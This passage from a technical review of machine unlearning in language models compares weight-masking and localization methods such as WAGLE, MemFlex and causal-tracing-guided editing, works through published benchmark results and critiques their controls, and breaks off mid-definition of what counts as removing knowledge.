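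The selection also depends heavily on $\gamma$. For TOFU and WMDP, $\gamma$ is 0.000001, so for a weight of 0.02 the second term is larger whenever the retain gradient exceeds 0.00000002. In a model with seven billion weights, a gradient with every entry that size would have a norm of only about 0.002. Real gradients usually have much larger norms, so the second term usually dominates and the score is roughly the product of the two gradients. In the example above, this score would select A and B, which the ratio excludes. For two other tasks, removing the Harry Potter books and reducing toxic output, $\gamma$ is 10,000 or more, so the first term dominates and the retain set hardly affects the selection.

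WAGLE works best when it updates 80% to 95% of the weights and freezes the rest. Computing the mask for TOFU takes about four minutes, and the unlearning itself takes half an hour. Jia and colleagues combined the mask with gradient difference, NPO and training on refusals. The next table gives their average scores for forgetting and utility, in that order, on the 10% version of TOFU with Llama-2-7B-chat. Higher is better for both.

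| Loss | All weights | Random mask | WAGLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.516 / 0.812 | 0.495 / 0.809 | 0.535 / 0.813 |
| NPO | 0.958 / 0.562 | 0.955 / 0.423 | 0.960 / 0.619 |
| Training on refusals | 0.723 / 0.889 | 0.719 / 0.877 | 0.742 / 0.894 |

WAGLE leads in every row, but mostly by a small margin. With gradient difference, the gain in forgetting comes almost entirely from one of four measures, a statistical test of how differently the unlearned model responds to the forget and retain sets. The WAGLE model forgot slightly less than the model with all weights trained, as measured by accuracy and by overlap with the original answers. The largest difference is in utility under NPO, where the random mask did much worse than no mask. Freezing a random fifth of the weights or less should not do that much harm, so this figure may depend heavily on the training settings.

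The gains on WMDP were larger. When Jia and colleagues trained all of Zephyr-7B's weights, gradient difference lowered MMLU accuracy from 58.2% to 44.6%, and NPO lowered it to 37.5%. With WAGLE, MMLU accuracy fell only to 55.3% and 50.3%, respectively, and accuracy on the hazardous questions was slightly lower than when all weights were trained. These tests did not include a random mask.

Jia and colleagues mapped the weights that WAGLE selected for refusal training on TOFU, with the mask set to include 80% of all weights. The mask included a larger share of the MLP, attention value and attention output weights than of the query and key weights, and it was densest in the early to middle layers. At this setting, no module can exceed the average density by more than a quarter, so the map is more informative about where WAGLE leaves weights out than about where it concentrates its selection.

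The map also does not show where the model stores the facts about the authors, because both terms of the score contain the forget gradient, which can be large in early layers regardless of what those layers store.

### Other scores

SalUn scores weights only by the size of their forget gradient and by default selects the top half. It does not use the retain set to choose them.

*To Forget or Not?* (Tian, Liang and colleagues, 2024) introduces MemFlex, a method for removing some facts about a person, such as a home address, while keeping others, such as literary awards. MemFlex scores whole modules. It replaces the answers to forget-set questions with random ones, computes the gradient, and averages it over five repetitions. It then does the same for the facts to be kept. MemFlex trains a module only if the forget gradient is large and the cosine similarity between the two gradients is low.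 Unlike a ratio of gradient sizes, the cosine accounts for sign, but it is informative only when computed over a whole module. On Llama-2 and Qwen-1.5 models that had learned the facts through LoRA, Tian and colleagues report an average improvement of about 8% in success over existing methods. On the private details of invented authors, the gain came from keeping the right facts, and forgetting was modest.

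The ratio in the worked example comes from Anjarlekar and Pombra (2026), in *LLM Unlearning using Gradient Ratio-Based Influence Estimation and Noise Injection*. Their score is

$$\frac{|g_{f,i}|}{|g_{r,i}| + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is now a small constant, set so that 5% of the retain gradients are smaller than it. It keeps the ratio from exploding when a retain gradient is nearly zero. This is a real risk, because the original model has already learned the retain set and many of those gradients may be little more than noise.

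The full method, GRIN, also adds random noise to the selected weights before training. Anjarlekar and Pombra argue that a well-trained model has small gradients, which would slow unlearning, and that noise makes them larger. But they train with Adam, which largely cancels the effect of a gradient's overall size on the update. If the noise helps, it may be because it damages the selected weights directly.

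Huo and colleagues used a similar ratio in MMUnlearner, a method for models that handle images and text. The ratio compares squared gradients on the image questions about the forgotten people with those on everything to be preserved, including text questions about the same people. A weight is selected if its ratio is at least 1, so the share selected is not fixed in advance, and all four weights in the example would be selected. The forget term changes only the selected weights, while the retain term can change every weight. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, MMUnlearner reduced accuracy on the image questions from 45.8% to 31.2%, while ordinary gradient difference reduced it to 40.0%. Accuracy on the text questions about the same people was nearly the same under both methods, at 34.2% and 33.6%.

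Published maps of three of these masks agree only in part:

| Mask | Model and forget set | Modules favoured | Layers favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAGLE | Llama-2-7B, TOFU | MLP, attention value and output | Early to middle |
| Gradient ratio | Llama-2-7B, TOFU | MLP, including gate and up | Nearly uniform |
| MMUnlearner | LLaVA-1.5-7B, invented people with portraits | MLP and attention | Middle |

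All three include the MLPs among the favoured modules. The first two masks come from the same benchmark and kind of model but have different layer profiles, so the profile depends on the attribution score as well as on the facts.

### Random masks as a control

If a score identifies the weights that matter, a mask based on it should beat a random mask of the same size. This comparison is less sensitive when the masks are large, because they overlap more. When 80% of the weights are selected, a random mask contains about 80% of the weights in WAGLE's mask.

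Anjarlekar and Pombra used smaller masks, trying shares from 20% to 80%. This tests their own score more strongly but may have put WAGLE at a disadvantage. In the next table, each pair of numbers gives the percent accuracy on what the model should forget, then on what it should keep. The TOFU row shows how often key facts appear in the model's answers.

| Test | All weights | Random mask | WAGLE | Gradient ratio | Ratio with noise |
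|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU 10%, refusals | 2.7 / 87.0 | 2.7 / 86.6 | 3.6 / 91.3 | 1.6 / 93.3 | 1.5 / 93.3 |
| WMDP cybersecurity, NPO | 28.2 / 57.1 | 34.0 / 58.0 | 27.4 / 56.2 | 28.0 / 57.0 | 26.0 / 57.7 |
| WMDP cybersecurity, gradient difference | 25.2 / 58.0 | 26.1 / 57.7 | 27.4 / 56.0 | 26.1 / 58.2 | 25.2 / 58.0 |

In the first row, the ratio protected retained facts clearly better than a random mask. In the second, the random mask produced less forgetting than the others. In the third, training every weight did exactly as well as the ratio with noise. On the 1% version of TOFU, the random mask and the ratio with noise performed almost equally. The 5% results are hard to use because the two have identical values on all ten measures of retained knowledge, which looks like a copying error.

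With gradient difference on the 10% version of TOFU, the ratio mask preserved more of the retain set than the random mask (78% against 61%), but also more of the forget set (57% against 39.5%). A gentler update could explain both differences, and a lower learning rate without a mask might achieve the same result.

Part of WAGLE's advantage on WMDP probably depends on how much damage the unlearning method does without a mask. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, training all the weights badly damaged Zephyr-7B, so a mask could help a lot. In Anjarlekar and Pombra's experiments, training all the weights lowered the MMLU score by at most about one point, and WAGLE did slightly worse than no mask. The tasks differed, however, since Jia and colleagues also removed biosecurity knowledge.

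Even a mask that outperforms a random one may not show where the facts are stored. *LACUNA* (2026) cites two studies in which success did not causally depend on targeting the parameters a localization method selected.

### An ablation of SalUn's mask

The most careful test of a mask so far used image classification. In *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) changed only the mask in SalUn and kept everything else the same. They used ResNet-18, a convolutional network with four main blocks ("layer 1" to "layer 4") followed by a classification head. It had been trained to sort small photographs into the 10 classes of CIFAR-10 or the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. They then trained it to forget one class, using random wrong labels for that class's images and correct labels for the rest.

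Habbati and colleagues used the same starting model, loss, learning rate and number of epochs in every run. They varied only which weights could change: the half with the largest forget gradients, a random half, the half with the highest Fisher information, or all of them. They repeated this for ten classes per dataset with three random seeds each.

On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the forgotten class fell to zero in all three main conditions: SalUn's mask, the random mask and no mask. To test whether the class could still be recognized from the model's features, Habbati and colleagues averaged the final features of five images from that class and assigned other images to the class with the nearest average.

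| Model | Images of the forgotten class recovered, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Original | 94.3% |
| SalUn's mask | 93.2% |
| Random mask | 93.9% |
| Fisher mask | 93.4% |
| No mask | 93.6% |
| Retrained without the class | 41.5% |

The masks made no meaningful difference, and a statistical test showed that their results were within five percentage points of each other. On CIFAR-100, the same measure was too noisy to settle the comparison. With a linear classifier trained on the features, the differences were at most 0.6 points on either dataset.

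This is good evidence that SalUn's selection did not help remove the class from the features. But none of the four versions removed much of it, so the experiment doesn't show whether the choice of mask would matter for an objective that removed more. It also provides little evidence about a mask's other purpose, which is to protect what the model should keep.

SalUn's masks were barely specific to the class, either. Habbati and colleagues measured overlap as the number of weights in both masks divided by the number in at least one, which gives 0.333 for two random halves. On CIFAR-10, masks for two different classes had an overlap of 0.397, and the overlap between a class's mask and one computed from the retained images was 0.395. (They also report that SalUn's masks overlap with random masks exactly as much as chance predicts. That is true of any fixed mask and is no evidence against SalUn.)

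They argue that this happens because the gradient is already concentrated in late layers before anyone applies a mask. On CIFAR-10, layer 3, layer 4 and the head account for about 92% of the squared gradient. But in a standard ResNet-18, those parts also hold about 94% of the weights. Any large mask will fall mostly there, whether or not it follows the gradient, so the 92% figure is weak evidence that the gradient is concentrated in late layers.

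A further experiment counts against the stronger form of the explanation. Habbati and colleagues froze layer 4 and the head and trained only the remaining 24.8% of the weights. Training took somewhat longer, but accuracy on the forgotten class still fell to between 0% and 4%, so the answers can change without updating late layers. Updating late layers did affect how the features were arranged on CIFAR-100, where the five-image test recovered 59.0% of the class after training only the early layers and 25.5% after SalUn. A linear classifier could still identify the class about equally well in both cases.

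### From image classifiers to language models

The same ablation design applies to language models, where testing a mask requires a random mask of the same size and an unmasked run, with the same loss and equally careful tuning. The overlap test would also be useful, because if the masks for virology and for an invented author were nearly the same, neither would show where the model stores that particular knowledge.

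The early-only result has a parallel in the Michael Jordan example, where training any of several parts could suppress the answer.

The depth profile is unlikely to carry over to transformers. About three quarters of ResNet-18's weights are in its last block and head, whereas a transformer's layers are usually all the same size. Habbati and colleagues tested no transformers and note that gradients may be distributed differently in them. Recognizing a cat also differs from recalling a fact about a person, because features learned from other animals are enough to recognize many cats, but a particular author's birthplace cannot be inferred from any amount of knowledge about other authors.

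The optimizers also differed. Habbati and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent, in which a weight with a tiny gradient hardly moves, so freezing it changes little. The tests of WAGLE and GRIN used forms of Adam, which can move such a weight by nearly a full step. Freezing low-gradient weights can therefore matter much more in a language model than in this ablation, and it did help in Han and colleagues' fine-tuning runs. At its TOFU setting, WAGLE's mask freezes weights for which at least one of the two gradients is small, so it may preserve retained abilities partly by preventing needless updates, whether or not the weights it updates store the targeted facts.

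## Testing whether it helps to unlearn where facts are stored

A weight mask can fail because it misses the weights that store a fact, or because updating those weights has no particular advantage. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found evidence of the second problem in model editing, which replaces a fact the model knows with a different one.

### Causal tracing and the best layer to edit

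Their main experiment used ROME, an editing method that Meng and colleagues introduced with causal tracing. ROME makes a small change to the output matrix of one MLP so that, for example, the model answers that a university in Madrid is in Sweden. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, ROME edits layer 6 by default because causal tracing gives early layers the highest scores on average. For many individual facts, however, the scores are highest in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If causal tracing shows where to edit, editing layer 6 should work less well for those facts.

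Hase and colleagues took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly and edited each one at nine different layers. They measured success as a share of the largest possible improvement,

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}},$$

where $p$ is the probability of the new, false answer. At layer 6, success had a correlation of −0.13 with the causal tracing score, so edits worked very slightly better where tracing found *less* information about the fact. In most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Over all the edits, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, causal tracing explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

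ROME's success rate varied little, averaging 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. The choice of layer probably explains so much of the variation mainly because edits to the last layer often fail.

Hase and colleagues answered part of this objection by repeating the comparison with four editing methods and five editing tasks. The choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, and causal tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. One task was to lower the probability of the right answer, as unlearning does, and tracing was no more useful there. It helped most in an artificial task that added noise to the subject's name, as causal tracing itself does.

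They suggest that an edit to one layer can override what several other layers add to the residual stream. The original fact could then remain in those layers after a successful edit. They would not have detected this, because they measured the model's answers to the original prompt, to paraphrases and to questions about similar subjects, but did not try to recover the old fact.

### Finding the fact lookup layers

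In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo and colleagues agree that causal tracing is a poor guide but argue that a better account of how models recall facts can still help. Causal tracing scores a component by its effect on the final output, so they expected it to favour the late components that extract an attribute over the earlier MLPs that look it up. A model edited only at the extraction stage might still look the fact up and express it another way.

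The experiments tested Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B on two datasets, one of the sports played by 1,567 athletes and the other CounterFact, which was also used in the ROME experiments. Finding the lookup layers required a different method for each dataset.

For the athletes, Guo and colleagues trained a probe on the activations after each layer to predict the athlete's sport. Probe accuracy rose sharply from layer 2 to layer 7 in Gemma-7B and from layer 2 to layer 8 in the other two models, so they treated the MLPs in those layers as the fact lookup stage. Some attention heads above layer 2 also affected the probes' accuracy, but they excluded these heads because earlier work had attributed fact lookup mainly to MLPs.

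CounterFact's answers are too varied for a simple probe, so they used path patching, which changes what one component passes to another while leaving other routes alone. It took two steps:

1. Patch the direct path from each attention head and MLP to the output. Components with a large effect on the score of the right answer, relative to a wrong one, belong to the extraction stage.
2. Patch the path from each MLP to those extraction components. The MLPs with the largest effect on the same difference belong to the lookup stage.

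They then fine-tuned only the selected components. For comparison, they fine-tuned components chosen by causal tracing or by attribution patching (a faster approximation of causal tracing), randomly chosen components, all MLPs, or the whole model.

### Changed question formats and relearning

In one task, the model had to forget the sport of every basketball player and keep the sports of all other athletes. The loss was based on $\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the right sport. Its push on that answer's score is proportional to $p$, so it fades as the model forgets, whereas the push from gradient ascent grows. The next table gives accuracy after training:

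| Components trained | Forgotten facts, original prompt | Forgotten facts, multiple choice | Retained facts | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact lookup MLPs | 0.002 | 0.110 | 0.995 | 0.613 |
| Whole model | 0.000 | 0.196 | 0.985 | 0.595 |
| All MLPs | 0.000 | 0.279 | 0.994 | 0.606 |
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.000 | 0.767 | 1.000 | 0.602 |
| Random selection | 0.952 | 0.822 | 0.980 | 0.612 |
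| Chosen by causal tracing | 0.201 | 0.849 | 0.998 | 0.611 |

Training the components that attribution patching selected gives the clearest example of shallow forgetting. The model then never gave the right sport in the original format, but chose it 76.7% of the time when the question listed four sports. The forgetting carried over to the new format much better when the lookup MLPs, all MLPs or the whole model were trained.

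The differences among those three are harder to interpret. Guessing among four options would score 0.25, so a model that had lost the facts should score about that. The right answer is "basketball" for every forgotten athlete and for no retained one, so the below-chance scores of 0.110 and 0.196 mean that the model avoids "basketball". A model that had only learned never to choose that word would score zero on the forgotten facts and lose nothing on the retained ones.

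The random selection is not a useful control here, because training the randomly selected parts hardly changed the model's answers, even in the original format. Guo and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for fact lookup, causal tracing and the whole model, but reused causal tracing's rate for the random selection.

A second task avoids the problem with "basketball". It assigned a wrong sport to 16 or 64 randomly chosen athletes and left other athletes from all three sports unchanged. Only edits to the lookup MLPs carried over meaningfully to multiple choice, where they beat the other selections by more than 40% in how often the model chose the newly assigned sport. On CounterFact, lookup edits also carried over best to multiple choice. They did best on rephrased prompts too, except when the facts were given in several batches, where a random selection beat them.

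Guo and colleagues then tested relearning on the edited athletes. They fine-tuned each model on the correct sports of half of these athletes and asked about the other half. Models that had unlearned through training of the lookup MLPs recovered about 20% of the forgotten information, compared with as much as 63% when the trained components were chosen by causal tracing. One athlete's sport can't be inferred from another's, so the recovered answers probably came from information that was still in the model.

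This gap is good evidence against causal tracing but weak evidence for restricting training to the lookup layers, because Guo and colleagues describe four other options in their appendix as competitive on the same test: the whole model, all MLPs, randomly chosen MLPs and randomly chosen components. Results on the other tasks don't distinguish the versions. When the model had to forget a whole sport, every version relearned it completely, because training on half of the basketball players is enough to teach the model the answer for the rest. On CounterFact, no version recovered more than 7%.

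Another attack gave a similar ranking. Guo and colleagues optimized a few vectors at the end of the prompt to recover the answers for half of the edited athletes, then tested them on the other half. In Gemma-2-9B, the vectors recovered over 60% of the other half's answers when unlearning had trained components chosen by their effects on the output, and less than 40% when it had trained the lookup MLPs, all MLPs or the whole model.

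They also applied the sport probes to the edited models. Probes in early layers still read the original sport almost perfectly after training on components chosen by output effects, and did so least often after training on the lookup MLPs. Part of this follows from the design, because if training changes only layers above layer 10, the activations up to layer 10 stay the same and a probe there must give its old answer. The sport is still available in models where the probes can read it, but a probe cannot show whether a lookup edit removed the sport or moved it into a form the probe does not detect.

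### Which weights the other methods alter

Guo and colleagues explain these results by arguing that the other methods mostly alter extraction components. To support this, they trained a mask that sets about six million weights to zero, chosen so that the model drops the target facts from CounterFact. The next table gives the share of each group of weights that the mask removed:

| Components the mask could use | Extraction heads | Extraction MLPs | Lookup MLPs |
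|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 1.3% | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| All MLPs | 0 | 0.13% | 0.15% |
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.60% | 0.14% | 0.12% |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 0.11% | 0.15% | 0.13% |

When the mask could remove weights from the whole model, it removed a clearly larger share of the weights in the extraction heads than in the lookup MLPs. The difference between the two groups of MLPs is tiny, and it reverses when the mask is limited to MLPs. The extraction heads have only 27 million weights, compared with over a billion in the lookup MLPs, so the whole-model mask removed fewer weights from the heads (about 359,000) than from the lookup MLPs (1.17 million). More than half of the six million weights removed belonged to neither stage.

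The row for attribution patching also needs a correction for which weights the mask could remove. Attribution patching had selected 60% of the weights in the extraction MLPs but only 9.1% of those in the lookup MLPs. The mask removed 0.24% of the available extraction MLP weights and 1.35% of the available lookup MLP weights, so training the mask favoured the lookup weights by a factor of more than five.

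The claim therefore holds for attention heads in two of the four rows, but not for MLPs. These masks also delete weights, whereas fine-tuning adjusts them, so the best places to apply each could differ. A simpler explanation for attribution patching's poor results is that its selection left out most of the lookup stage, so training could not change those parts.

### Random value vectors against scored ones

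In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025; not the team behind the Unlearning Depth Score) reached a more sceptical conclusion than Guo and colleagues. They trained only selected value vectors in Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, using the 10% version of TOFU.

They wanted to compare methods at equal levels of damage, because a method can always forget more by damaging the model more. They first unlearned each model until it had forgotten nearly everything in the forget set, then mixed its weights with the original ones,

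$$\theta_{\text{mixed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{original}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}},$$

and varied $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. This gives a series of models that range from no unlearning to full unlearning. Two scores summarize the series:

- The area score uses extraction strength, which depends on how much of an answer one has to supply before the model completes the rest correctly. If the model needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer, the strength is 0.75. The area score is the area under a curve that plots retention against forgetting, both measured in this way. A higher value means a better trade-off.
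- The fixed-utility score is TOFU's forget quality at the point where model utility has fallen to 95% of its original value. The values are negative because they are logarithms, and higher is better.

In the first experiment, Lee and colleagues used three existing scores to rank value vectors and ran NPO on the top 10%. Two of the scores, WAGLE and MemFlex, use gradients. The third, Activations, multiplies the size of a value vector's coefficient by the vector's length. As a control, they ran NPO on a random 10% of the value vectors and averaged the results over three draws.

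| Selection | Area, Llama | Fixed utility, Llama | Area, OLMo | Fixed utility, OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Activations | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

The random selection had the best result in every column, although its lead over WAGLE in the first column was smaller than the variation between random draws. This is possibly because value vectors that are active on many kinds of text tend to get high scores, since large coefficients also produce large gradients. Changing those vectors would also damage retained answers.

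This version of WAGLE averages its scores over each value vector, while the original scores individual weights. Lee and colleagues therefore also ran the original procedure on Llama, updating the top 80% of weights. This gave an area of 0.532 and a fixed-utility score of −13.54, compared with 0.536 and −11.40 for a random 80%. Selecting 5% of the value vectors, or replacing NPO with RMU, gave WAGLE a very slight lead over random selection in area but again a worse fixed-utility score.

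Jia and colleagues found that WAGLE did slightly better than a random mask on TOFU. But they compared the models at the end of one training run each, so differences in how far each run had gone could explain some of that lead.

### Facts planted in known value vectors

The random selection might have won only because the scores failed to find the right vectors. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues created models in which they knew where training had put the facts:

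1. Fine-tune a model on the retain set, updating all its weights. This is the retain model.
2. Pick a random 10% of the value vectors across all layers. Train on the forget set, updating only these vectors. Everything the model learns about the forgotten authors is now in changes to this planted region.
3. Unlearn the forget set, updating either the planted region or a different random 10% of the value vectors.

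They used four methods: NPO, DPO with refusals, RMU, and WGA, a form of gradient ascent that gives more weight to tokens the model is confident about. Each setting had five runs. In the next table, each pair gives the result for the planted region first and for the other region second:

| Model and method | Area score | Fixed-utility score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, WGA | 0.593 / 0.586 | −10.00 / −10.33 |
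| Llama, NPO | 0.619 / 0.625 | −8.56 / −9.45 |
| Llama, DPO | 0.492 / 0.497 | −13.60 / −13.26 |
| Llama, RMU | 0.502 / 0.506 | −13.64 / −13.75 |
| OLMo, WGA | 0.605 / 0.609 | −13.77 / −13.88 |
| OLMo, NPO | 0.639 / 0.638 | −14.33 / −14.19 |
| OLMo, DPO | 0.568 / 0.561 | −13.52 / −13.62 |
| OLMo, RMU | 0.439 / 0.437 | −13.62 / −12.95 |

The planted region did better in nine of the 16 comparisons and the other region in seven. The p-values ranged from 0.31 to 0.72, so none of the differences was statistically significant.

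A high p-value doesn't prove that two settings are equal. This hardly matters for the area scores, since their averages never differ by more than 0.007, but the fixed-utility scores are noisier. With NPO on Llama, the planted region scored 0.89 higher, but individual runs varied by well over 1. If we treat the runs as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 1.1, so the experiment can't rule out a two-point advantage for the planted region with NPO.

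No setting came close to the retain model at this point in the trade-off either. The best average log p-value in TOFU's forget quality test was −8.56, while a p-value of 0.05 would be −1.3 with base-10 logarithms or −3.0 with natural ones. The experiment therefore compares methods applied in two places, neither of which gave good unlearning when the loss of utility was limited to 5%.

Lee and colleagues anticipated part of this concern, that the losses might have been too indirect to benefit from having the right region. They ran another test on Llama in which the loss was the squared distance between each MLP's output and the corresponding output in the retain model. Training outside the planted region matched the retain model's MLP outputs about as well as training inside it.

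### Cancelling a fact without changing where it is stored

The formula for the MLP's output helps to explain this result. Let $T$ be the planted value vectors in one layer and $\Delta v_i$ the change that training on the forget set made to each. At a given token position, the fact adds

$$\sum_{i \in T} m_i\,\Delta v_i$$

to the residual stream, where $m_i$ are the MLP coefficients. Training a different set $R$ in the same layer can cancel this if it finds changes $\Delta v'_j$ such that

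$$\sum_{j \in R} m_j\,\Delta v'_j = -\sum_{i \in T} m_i\,\Delta v_i.$$

Each MLP in Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 value vectors, so $R$ contains about 1,430 of them per layer. Changing these vectors can satisfy the equation exactly at up to about 1,430 token positions, as long as the coefficients at those positions are linearly independent. The forget set has more positions than that, and the changes must also leave retained answers unchanged, so the cancellation is only approximate.

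Cancelling the planted change gives the right output only where the coefficients of the two sets keep the same relation. In the two-vector example from the first section, "basketball" comes from $v_1 = (3,0)$ and "football" from $v_2 = (0,1)$. Suppose that a reworded question activates the second key much less:

| | Output on the original prompt, $m = (2, 1)$ | Output on the reworded question, $m = (2, 0.2)$ |
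|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | (6, 1) | (6, 0.2) |
| $v_1$ erased | (0, 1) | (0, 0.2) |
| $v_2$ changed to (−6, 1) | (0, 1) | (4.8, 0.2) |

The two changes give identical outputs on the original prompt, so no score based on that prompt could distinguish them. If unlearning only cancelled "basketball", the answer returns on the reworded question. It would also return after further training that happened to weaken the change to $v_2$.

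### How the two designs differ

If this explanation is right, Lee and colleagues would find no difference on the questions used for unlearning, even if one existed on other questions. Guo and colleagues did test other question formats, but their experiment differs in several further ways:

| | Guo and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Regions compared | Whole components, often at different depths | Value vectors scattered across all layers |
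| Origin of the facts | Pretraining | Fine-tuning restricted to known vectors |
| Evidence for where the facts are | Probes and path patching | The experimenters' own choice |
| Tests after training | Multiple choice, rephrasing, relearning, probes | Trade-off between forgetting and retention |

In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the planted and alternative value vectors are scattered across the same layers, receive the same inputs and write to the same residual stream. The result therefore shows that one set of value vectors can substitute for another at the same depth, but not whether a late MLP can substitute for an early one. Guo and colleagues compared different depths and found that late components did worse once the question format changed.

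Both experiments have limits that come from how the model learned the facts. Lee and colleagues taught the facts by fine-tuning only a random 10% of the value vectors. They chose 10% because the model then learned the forget set about as well as when all its weights could change. Pretraining can also use keys and attention, so it probably stores facts differently, and Lee and colleagues say their findings may not carry over to models trained without this restriction. Guo and colleagues used facts from pretraining, but they had to infer where those facts were stored. The sport becomes readable from the activations at the lookup MLPs, which is consistent with storage there but doesn't prove it.

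Unlike Lee and colleagues, Guo and colleagues also never compared their selections at equal damage. Retention and MMLU accuracy were similar across the rows of the basketball table, so differences in damage probably don't explain the large failures of causal tracing and attribution patching. They could explain the much smaller lead of the lookup MLPs over the whole model.

Both designs support several conclusions. Many parts of a model can suppress an answer in the format used for training. Current attribution scores are unreliable for choosing individual value vectors, and a component's effect on the output is unreliable for choosing layers. Training that leaves out the early and middle MLPs is more likely to fail when the question changes. Neither experiment shows that training *only* the weights that store a fact beats training a broader region that includes them.

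### Later tests

Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, planted facts in Qwen2.5-7B through known sets of weights, either the model's own or an added LoRA adapter. They could tell where a fact was stored almost perfectly, scoring 0.981 where guessing would score 0.5. They then ran NPO in each place for 36 facts. Unlearning worked better in the place that stored the fact for only 17 of them.

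That figure is close to chance because unlearning through LoRA gave the better result for 35 of the 36 facts. If half of the facts were planted in each place, as the study's 18 matched pairs suggest, the better place to unlearn a fact would match the place it was stored about half the time. As with the layers in Hase and colleagues' experiment, some places were easier to train regardless of what they stored.

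Qian and colleagues also compared selections of value vectors on a dataset derived from TOFU, using Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Their score is the amount of forgetting minus the damage. A random selection scored 0.13 higher than WAGLE with NPO and 0.29 higher with SimNPO. It also scored higher than a selection based on where facts are stored, by 0.03 and 0.16 respectively. Their own method, which predicts how the actual update will affect both forgetting and damage, scored less than 0.01 higher than the random selection. This agrees with Lee and colleagues' first experiment on two other models.

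*LACUNA* gives more support to the idea that it matters where facts are stored. It continued pretraining OLMo models, with one and seven billion weights, on invented personal details. The people were divided into six groups, and training on each group's details could update only that group's own random 5% of the eligible weights. Three groups formed the forget set. An "oracle" method then applied gradient difference to exactly the weights assigned to those three groups.

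The experimenters tested whether the details could return by fine-tuning each unlearned model on other people's details and asking about each forgotten person 200 times. The oracle leaked fewer people's email addresses than SimNPO, MemFlex or AlphaEdit, an editing method that changes MLP output matrices. For phone and driver's licence numbers, it did no better than SimNPO.

The oracle's advantage could have two other explanations. First, in the smaller model, the oracle had already forgotten email addresses more thoroughly than SimNPO before the attack, matching 1.6% of the correct tokens compared with 17.7%. On phone numbers, SimNPO had forgotten more, and the oracle lost its advantage. Second, the oracle benefits from having the forget and retain sets in separate weights, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee. In Lee and colleagues' models, training on the retain set had used all the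 weights. *LACUNA* doesn't test gradient difference on an equally large random set of weights, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from choosing the right ones.

*Where Identity Lives* uses causal tracing over the image tokens to rank the MLP layers in models that handle images and text, then trains only the highest-ranked layers. It reports that this reduced collateral damage. That alone doesn't show that causal tracing picked the right layers, because training fewer layers might have reduced the damage whichever layers they were. The method also selects whole layers, so its results don't show which sets of vectors to choose within a layer.

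### An experiment that would separate storage from depth

Guo and colleagues' results have two possible explanations. Early and middle MLPs may be good places to unlearn because they store the facts, or because many later components depend on what they write, so a change there affects many ways of asking a question. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could plant facts at different depths and unlearn them at different depths:

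| | Unlearn in early MLPs | Unlearn in late MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| Facts planted in early MLPs | Same place | Different place |
| Facts planted in late MLPs | Different place | Same place |

If where the facts are stored matters, unlearning should work best in the layers that hold them. Early MLPs should be the best place to unlearn in both rows if depth is what matters. Each cell would also need a control that trains the same number of value vectors in the same layers but outside the planted set. According to the cancellation argument, training these vectors should work as well as training the planted ones on the original questions, but worse on reworded ones. A run that trains the whole model would show whether restricting the training helps at all.

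Each version would need its own learning rate and several runs, and the comparison should use models with equal forgetting and equal utility on the original questions. The experimenter would then ask the questions in new formats and fine-tune on half of the forgotten facts to see whether the other half returns. Part of this test could already be run on *LACUNA*'s released models. These models can't test depth because their masks are random across nearly all layers, but running gradient difference on an equally large random set of weights would provide the missing control.

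## Whether blocking retrieval counts as removing knowledge

An unlearned model can stop giving an answer while the weights that store the fact stay the same. Whether this counts as removing the knowledge depends on the definition of removal. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) separates removal, which eliminates the influence of chosen training data on a model's parameters, from suppression, which controls what the model outputs. It warns that treating the two as interchangeable creates confusion about what unlearning can do for privacy, copyright and safety.

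### Four standards

Researchers judge unlearning by at least four standards:

- Output: the model no longer gives the fact when asked.
- Retain model: nobody can tell the unlearned model from one trained without the forget set.
- Encoding: no component of the model still encodes the fact.
- Recovery: nobody can get the fact back with reasonable effort.

Judging removal by a model's outputs is the easiest standard to test. According to *K-Bench* (2026), methods that change weights rest on the assumption that answers to held-out questions are enough to show what knowledge remains. Most evaluations of large models use such proxies. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* distinguishes them from verifying that internal representations are gone.

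The Michael Jordan example shows how one model can meet some standards and fail others. Suppose again that unlearning changed only the layer 1 head that brings "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", and that no other head can do this.

| Standard | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Ask which sport Michael Jordan plays | Pass |
| Retain model | Ask about Michael Johnson, the sprinter | Fail, because a retain model can still combine his names |
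| Encoding | Inspect the value vectors in layer 5 | Fail |
| Recovery through prompts | Ask about Michael Jordan in many different ways | Pass |
| Recovery through the weights | Fine-tune on text about other people called Michael | Fail, if this repairs the head |

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a formal definition of removal that does not depend on where a fact is stored. Take a question that nobody could answer by guessing, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let $Y$ be the right answer, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U$ the unlearning method. The method removes the information if and only if

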